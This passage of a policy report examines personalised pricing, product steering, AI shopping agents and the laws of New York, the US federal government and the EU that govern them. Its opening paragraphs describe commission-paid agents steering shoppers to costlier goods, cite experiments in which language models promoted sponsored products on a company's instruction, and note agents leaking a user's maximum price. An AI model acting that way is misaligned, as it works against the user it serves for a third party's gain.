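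How an agent earns money affects what its owner is likely to choose. Ichihashi and Smolin note that, when they wrote, AI assistants earned most of their revenue from users. A subscription gives the company a reason to keep users satisfied, although a user can't easily tell how good her agent's choices are. If shoppers pay nothing, the company has to earn money elsewhere, for instance from sellers.

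How the agent is paid matters too. Suppose it earns a 5% commission on whatever our shopper buys. It gets 4 for the plain coffee machine at 80 and 4.75 for the fancy one at 95, so steering her to the fancy one earns it only 0.75 more but leaves her 10 worse off. A company that wants to keep her as a customer might forgo such a small gain. But if the maker of the fancy machine pays 15% instead, the agent gets 14.25 for it, which is 10.25 more than for the plain one. A commission also gives the agent less reason to look for low prices. If it finds the plain machine for 74 at the other shop, our shopper saves 6 and the agent loses 0.30.

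An agent can charge sellers and still be loyal to shoppers. In the model, the best rule for shoppers stays the same even if the algorithm can collect fees from sellers, as long as it still aims to benefit shoppers. Shoppers are at risk when the fees change that aim. The earlier experiments with e-books and flights show how readily language models promote a sponsored product when a company tells them to.

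The company that runs a shopping agent may also learn more about a shopper than any single shop does. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, by Rijo (2026), describes the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. When a user asks the assistant to find something, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity can therefore see pages from several shops, while each shop sees only its own. An agent connected to a shopper's email could also read her receipts and plans.

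A shopper needs her agent to know the most she would pay, so that it can judge offers, and to keep that figure from the seller. An agent that opens a negotiation with "my user will pay up to 100 for this machine" has given away her information rent. If the agent shops through her own account, the shop can still link the visit to her purchase history.

### Can a shop keep agents out?

An agent can compare prices only at shops it can visit. According to Campbell's Engadget report, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026), Amazon has tried to keep Perplexity's assistant out of its customers' accounts, in a dispute that became public in November 2025. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that barred the assistant while the case continued.

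The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges decided that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers don't contact those computers directly. A similar claim under Californian law failed for the same reason, as Rijo explains. The court also said that banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

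Amazon then asked all the Ninth Circuit's judges to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

The dispute continues in the lower court. By 21 September, Amazon had filed a new version of its complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

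The August ruling gives agents only limited protection. It prevents Amazon from using these hacking laws against an assistant that works through a browser on the shopper's own machine. A court might treat an agent differently if it visits shops from its company's servers. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, and the ruling doesn't require Amazon to make its pages work for them.

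A small shop that blocks agents risks losing customers to shops that allow them. Amazon probably risks less, because many people will look there anyway. If our shopper's agent can't search Amazon, it can't tell her whether the plain coffee machine is cheaper there, and she has to go back to a page that Amazon has arranged for her.

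## What does the law require, and what does it leave alone?

A law can ban a practice, make sellers disclose it, let shoppers switch it off, or forbid manipulation in general. Most of the new rules concern prices. The shop from an earlier example, which sells a basic product for 10 and a premium one for 15, can show how much of the rest of the page they cover. Its software shows the premium product first to shopper A, who buys it and gains 1. If she had seen the basic product first, she would have bought that and gained 4. Shopper B sees the basic product first, but both shoppers see the same two prices.

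### Bans on personalised prices

On 12 November 2026, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to pass a bill banning surveillance pricing. The official summary, on intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), defines the practice as using an algorithm and personal data to set all or part of a price, so that people pay different amounts for the same thing. The ban would exempt "bona fide" (genuine) discounts and some regulated activities. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that it would apply in stores as well as online.

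The bill was not yet law on 4 December because it was still awaiting Mayor Zohran Mamdani's signature. Headlines such as EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* were premature. Mamdani has praised the bill, but The Chief's *Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (2026) noted the day after the vote that he had not said whether he would sign it. Under the city's charter, the bill could become law without his signature if he does not veto it within 30 days, or if 34 council members vote to override his veto.

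The city could fine a company up to $1,000 per violation. Each affected consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation, but small businesses can avoid a fine by promptly correcting the problem (Berthiaume, 2026, *New York City bans surveillance pricing*). Suppose our coffee-machine shop quotes a keen shopper 99 instead of 80 and earns 19 more. If the city imposes the maximum fine on about one such sale in fifty, the fines outweigh the extra earnings.

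Catching one in fifty may be difficult, because a shopper normally sees only her own price. The summary mentions no right to ask which data shaped that price. She could complain to the city's consumer agency, DCWP, which would investigate. The agency had asked the council to let shoppers sue companies too, but the summary mentions only enforcement by DCWP.

The state legislature passed a similar bill, the One Fair Price Act, in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign it. As amended, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2025) would let courts impose penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and order companies to compensate shoppers. The state attorney general would enforce it. The ban would start 180 days after the bill became law, which would be the end of June 2027 if Hochul signed on 31 December.

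Hochul can demand changes as a condition of signing. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* warns that a state law overriding the city's could weaken or remove the city's new protections. The Assembly's text contains no clause that overrides city law, but Hochul's changes could add one.

Seattle adopted its ban earlier in the autumn. It covers only large grocery retailers, online and in physical stores, and requires them to post prices clearly and make those prices available to all shoppers. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey also have bans, and Maryland's concerns food prices. In *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, Schwartz (2026) urged California legislators to pass a bill that was pending in June. Consumer Reports did not include California in its November list of places with a ban, so the bill had apparently not become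 law by then.

Lawmakers have acted on limited evidence about how common the practice is. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that the New York council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company, who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that such pricing takes away an advantage consumers had when sellers set prices without knowing who would pay them. Economists call this advantage an information rent.

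None of this helps shopper A. The New York bills apply when different customers face different prices for the same product, and everyone in her shop can buy the basic product for 10. The state bill also forbids companies from collecting personal data to facilitate surveillance pricing, but a shop that collects the same data to rank its products would not break that rule.

A ban on personalised prices could push sellers towards steering. When our coffee-machine shop could charge its keen shopper 99 for the plain machine, it earned 39 and she gained 1. Under the ban, it can sell her the plain machine at 80 and earn 20, or steer her to the fancy machine by putting it first at 95 and earn 30. She would gain 20 from the plain machine but only 10 from the fancy one. If the shop steers her, the ban still helps her, but she recovers only 9 of the 19 she lost to the personal price.

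### Would a ban end discounts?

Businesses mainly object that shoppers would lose discounts. Uber's spokesperson Josh Gold told Kim that the city's bill would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers. Restaurants on Uber Eats can offer discounts based on a person's searches and previous orders. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, who sponsored the bill, replied that it would not affect discounts.

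Under the state bill, much depends on the type of data. The bill allows a personal discount only if the company discloses the conditions and offers the discount to everyone who meets them. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) summarises the exemption similarly. The table applies the Assembly's text to several common offers.

| Discount | Under the state bill |
|---|---|
| For all members of a loyalty scheme, on published terms | Allowed |
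| For teachers or veterans who identify themselves as such | Allowed |
| For customers who have bought less often from this shop | Allowed, if the shop uses only its own purchase records |
| For a restaurant's new customers on a delivery app | Allowed once per customer |
| For one shopper because of what she searched for | Banned |
| For one shopper because she left an item in her cart | Banned |

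In Uber's example, therefore, a restaurant could still offer discounts to reward previous orders and attract first-time customers, but it could not base a discount on what someone had searched for.

The Business Council of New York State (2026) gives the example of a retailer that tells a shopper the coat she left in her online cart has become cheaper and offers her another 10% off. The council argued, from an earlier version of the bill, that this would be illegal. The Assembly's text supports that reading for the extra 10%, because leaving a coat in a cart is not a purchase. The retailer could still email her about a sale open to everybody. A ban on personal discount codes for abandoned carts would leave the sixty hesitant shoppers in the earlier example without their coffee machines.

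Campaigners object that the exemptions are too broad. The pharmacy in the FTC staff's example, which sent discount codes to occasional customers but not to regulars, could probably continue if it published the rule, and its regulars would still pay more. Consumer Reports makes the same complaint about the city's bill, describing a shop that denies a customer a discount on nappies because her late-night orders and fast delivery suggest a parent too desperate to compare prices.

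Consumer Reports also worries about the exemption in the city's bill that lets retailers use a shopper's location to account for local supply and demand. Residents of a neighbourhood with few grocery shops and poor public transport may keep ordering deliveries at a higher price because they have little choice. A seller could describe that price as a response to demand, but it also reflects the seller's bargaining power, since buyers there have worse alternatives.

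The state bill also leaves room for shops to personalise who hears about a discount. A shop may use a general discount to attract a new customer or win back an old one, unless the customer has opted out of such messages. It could therefore keep a code open to everyone but show it prominently only to people it expects to hesitate. The same price would be available to everyone, but customers who were not shown the code and did not search for it would pay more, so the arrangement of the page would have some of the effect of a personalised price.

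Some firms might also drop discounts that remain legal. The Partnership for New York City argued in *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that companies facing different city and state rules would probably abandon all pricing programmes that use data. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for online businesses, also warned about conflicting rules. Both were discussing an earlier version of the city's bill. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports instead expects some businesses to change their pricing nationwide to match New York's rules.

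Private lawsuits would increase the risk for companies. Matt Henning of Tech:NYC, whose members include Amazon and Instacart, told The American Prospect (*New York City Wants to End Surveillance Pricing*, 2026) that firms exposed to lawsuits over unclear laws would stop offering loyalty discounts as a precaution. New Jersey's ban on surveillance pricing in groceries does let shoppers sue, according to EPIC, so its effects may eventually show whether he is right.

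The economics supports part of the objection to a ban. In Dubé and Misra's experiment, most customers paid less under personalised prices, though customers as a group were worse off. Where several sellers have the same data, they may also use it to undercut each other. A ban prevents these price cuts as well as the increases. The case for a ban is therefore strongest in markets where shoppers have few alternatives or misjudge what they are buying. New York's ban would cover nearly every market, while Seattle's covers groceries, which households buy regularly and often from several shops. On theory alone, groceries are not the obvious place to start, except in neighbourhoods with only one supermarket.

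### Making sellers disclose a personalised price

New York State's disclosure law took effect in November 2025. A company that uses an algorithm and a shopper's personal data to set her price must display this sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The act, published by the New York State Senate, defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device, so a shop can't avoid the notice by identifying shoppers by a cookie instead of a name.

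The act does not prohibit the practice, as Mondaq's *Countdown to Data Privacy Day 2026* points out. It exempts insurers, regulated financial institutions, some subscription offers, and taxi and ride-hailing companies that use location only to calculate a fare from a trip's distance and duration. *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* (2025) explains that the attorney general must first send a company a warning letter with time to comply, and can then seek up to $1,000 per violation without proving that it harmed anyone. A company therefore risks little under this act by waiting for the letter before complying.

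The One Fair Price Act would remove both the required sentence and the required warning. If Governor Hochul signs it, New York will have gone from requiring disclosure to a ban in just over a year.

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell shoppers before they buy if the price was personalised by automated decision-making. Sellers don't have to say which data they used or what other people pay. The duty doesn't cover prices that simply change with demand.

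Under the FTC's draft policy statement of 19 August 2026, companies would have to disclose clearly that they had used detailed information about a consumer to personalise her price, and name the types of data. TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026) reports two of the agency's examples: a food-delivery company that charges a customer more because of her personal data, and a ride-hailing company that raises a fare because it knows the customer has no rival's app on her phone. In the second case, the company has learned that she has no quick way to compare prices, rather than how much she wants the ride.

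The FTC says it cannot ban personalised pricing under its current powers. It can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A clear notice gives a shopper some chance to avoid a higher price, which may be why the draft statement concentrates on disclosure. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, called the statement "two years too late and not nearly enough".

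Shoppers cannot tell from any of these notices whether they are overpaying. A shopper offered the plain coffee machine at 72 to win her over would see the same New York notice as one charged 99, and neither would learn that the usual price was 80. The FTC's draft would give shoppers more detail about the data a shop used, such as their location and browsing history, but they still would not know how their price compared with the usual one.

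Long notices are hard to read, and shoppers may never find them, as New York's attorney general complained about Instacart's. In principle, the state act deals with this fairly well, because the sentence it requires is short and has to appear near the price. But people will probably learn to ignore it if it appears beside hundreds of products. In the British headphone experiment, explaining the ranking hardly changed what people chose, although that ranking already served them well.

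Disclosure can still work without every customer reading the notice. A journalist can count how often the notice appears, and a shopping agent can respond to it by checking another shop. A retailer may also give up a practice it would be embarrassed to announce. All of these effects depend on the seller displaying the notice honestly.

A notice about prices does not help shopper A, because her shop has no personalised prices to disclose. The FTC's overview counts a tailored selection of products as surveillance pricing, but the disclosure duty in the August draft applies to price offers.

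A separate EU rule requires online marketplaces to tell shoppers the main criteria that determine the order of search results and the relative importance of each. If A's shop were a marketplace with third-party sellers, she could look up whether past purchases affected her page, but she could not tell from a list of criteria that the basic product would have suited her better. The rule would not apply if the shop sold only its own goods.

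### A page without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, goes further and covers recommender systems, which include the software that chooses and orders products on a marketplace. Platforms must explain the main criteria these systems use, in plain language, in their terms and conditions. If users can choose between several rankings, platforms must make the control easy to reach from the part of the page that the software orders. Small companies are exempt from these duties.

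Very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess someone's characteristics, such as interests, behaviour or finances. The European Commission has placed several shopping and travel services in this group, including Amazon, AliExpress, Booking.com, Google Shopping, Shein, Temu and Zalando.

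The version without profiling does not have to be the default, so users have to find it and switch to it. The act doesn't require platforms to publish how many people switch. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether few people use the option because they like their personalised page or because they never found the alternative.

Suppose A shops on one of these platforms and switches profiling off. The platform then has to show her a page that ignores what it has inferred about her, but it still decides what that page looks like. She gains 4 instead of 1 if the basic product comes first, but still gains only 1 if the premium product comes first for everybody. B would leave the premium-first page without buying anything.

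As before, the second page earns more if over a third of shoppers are like A, and in that case the switch would not help her. The switch removes personalisation but leaves the platform free to favour high-margin products, as long as it favours them for everyone. A stronger rule would specify the alternative, for example a list sorted by price or by sales. Shoppers could still do badly with such a list. At Wayfair, they gained about $25 per purchase from fully personalised rankings compared with a bestseller list.

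### Rules against manipulation

The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from designing their pages in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Lawyers and designers call these designs dark patterns. The act's examples include pestering people to reconsider a choice they have made and making it harder to cancel a service than to sign up.

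This prohibition does not apply to practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the directive covers most of what a shop does to sell to consumers. The directive applies to ordinary retailers as well as platforms. It bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. When a seller targets a particular group, the test is the average member of that group.

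A's purchase meets part of that test, since she would have bought the basic product if it had come first. But the shop has told her nothing false and put no pressure on her. Supermarkets have long put profitable goods at eye level, and a court that treated every such arrangement as unfair would have to rule against most shops. Her case would be stronger if the premium product appeared under a heading such as "Best for you" when the software had ranked products by profit margin. It would be stronger still if the shop had found that she makes poor choices late at night and had shown her the premium product only then.

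The table compares a personalised price with two versions of A's page. In the second column, a retailer sells its own goods. In the third, a very large marketplace arranges the page for other sellers.

| Rule | Personalised price | Costlier goods first, at a retailer | Costlier goods first, on a very large marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City and State bills | Banned, except for some discounts | Not covered | Not covered |
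| New York's current act and the FTC's draft | Seller must disclose it | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU notice of personalised prices | Seller must disclose it | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU duties to explain rankings | Not covered | Not covered | Platform must give the main criteria |
| EU option without profiling | Not covered | Not covered | Platform must offer it |
| General rules on unfair or misleading practices | Only if unfair or misleading | Only if unfair or misleading | Only if unfair or misleading |

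Only the last row applies to a retailer's page, and it is the hardest to prove. An investigator would need the ranking rule, the margins and the page that A would otherwise have seen. The Digital Services Act lets regulators require very large platforms to provide data and explain how their recommender systems work. Approved researchers can also request data, but only to study certain serious risks to the public. The act places no such duty on ordinary retailers.

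The European Commission wants to fill some of the gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. In 2025 it consulted the public on deceptive design and unfair personalisation, including practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities. In its work programme, it planned to propose the act in the last quarter of 2026. The act would still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so it does not yet bind any shop. To help shopper A, it would have to cover retailers that sell only their own goods, and define when showing products in an order that favours the seller becomes unfair to the buyer.
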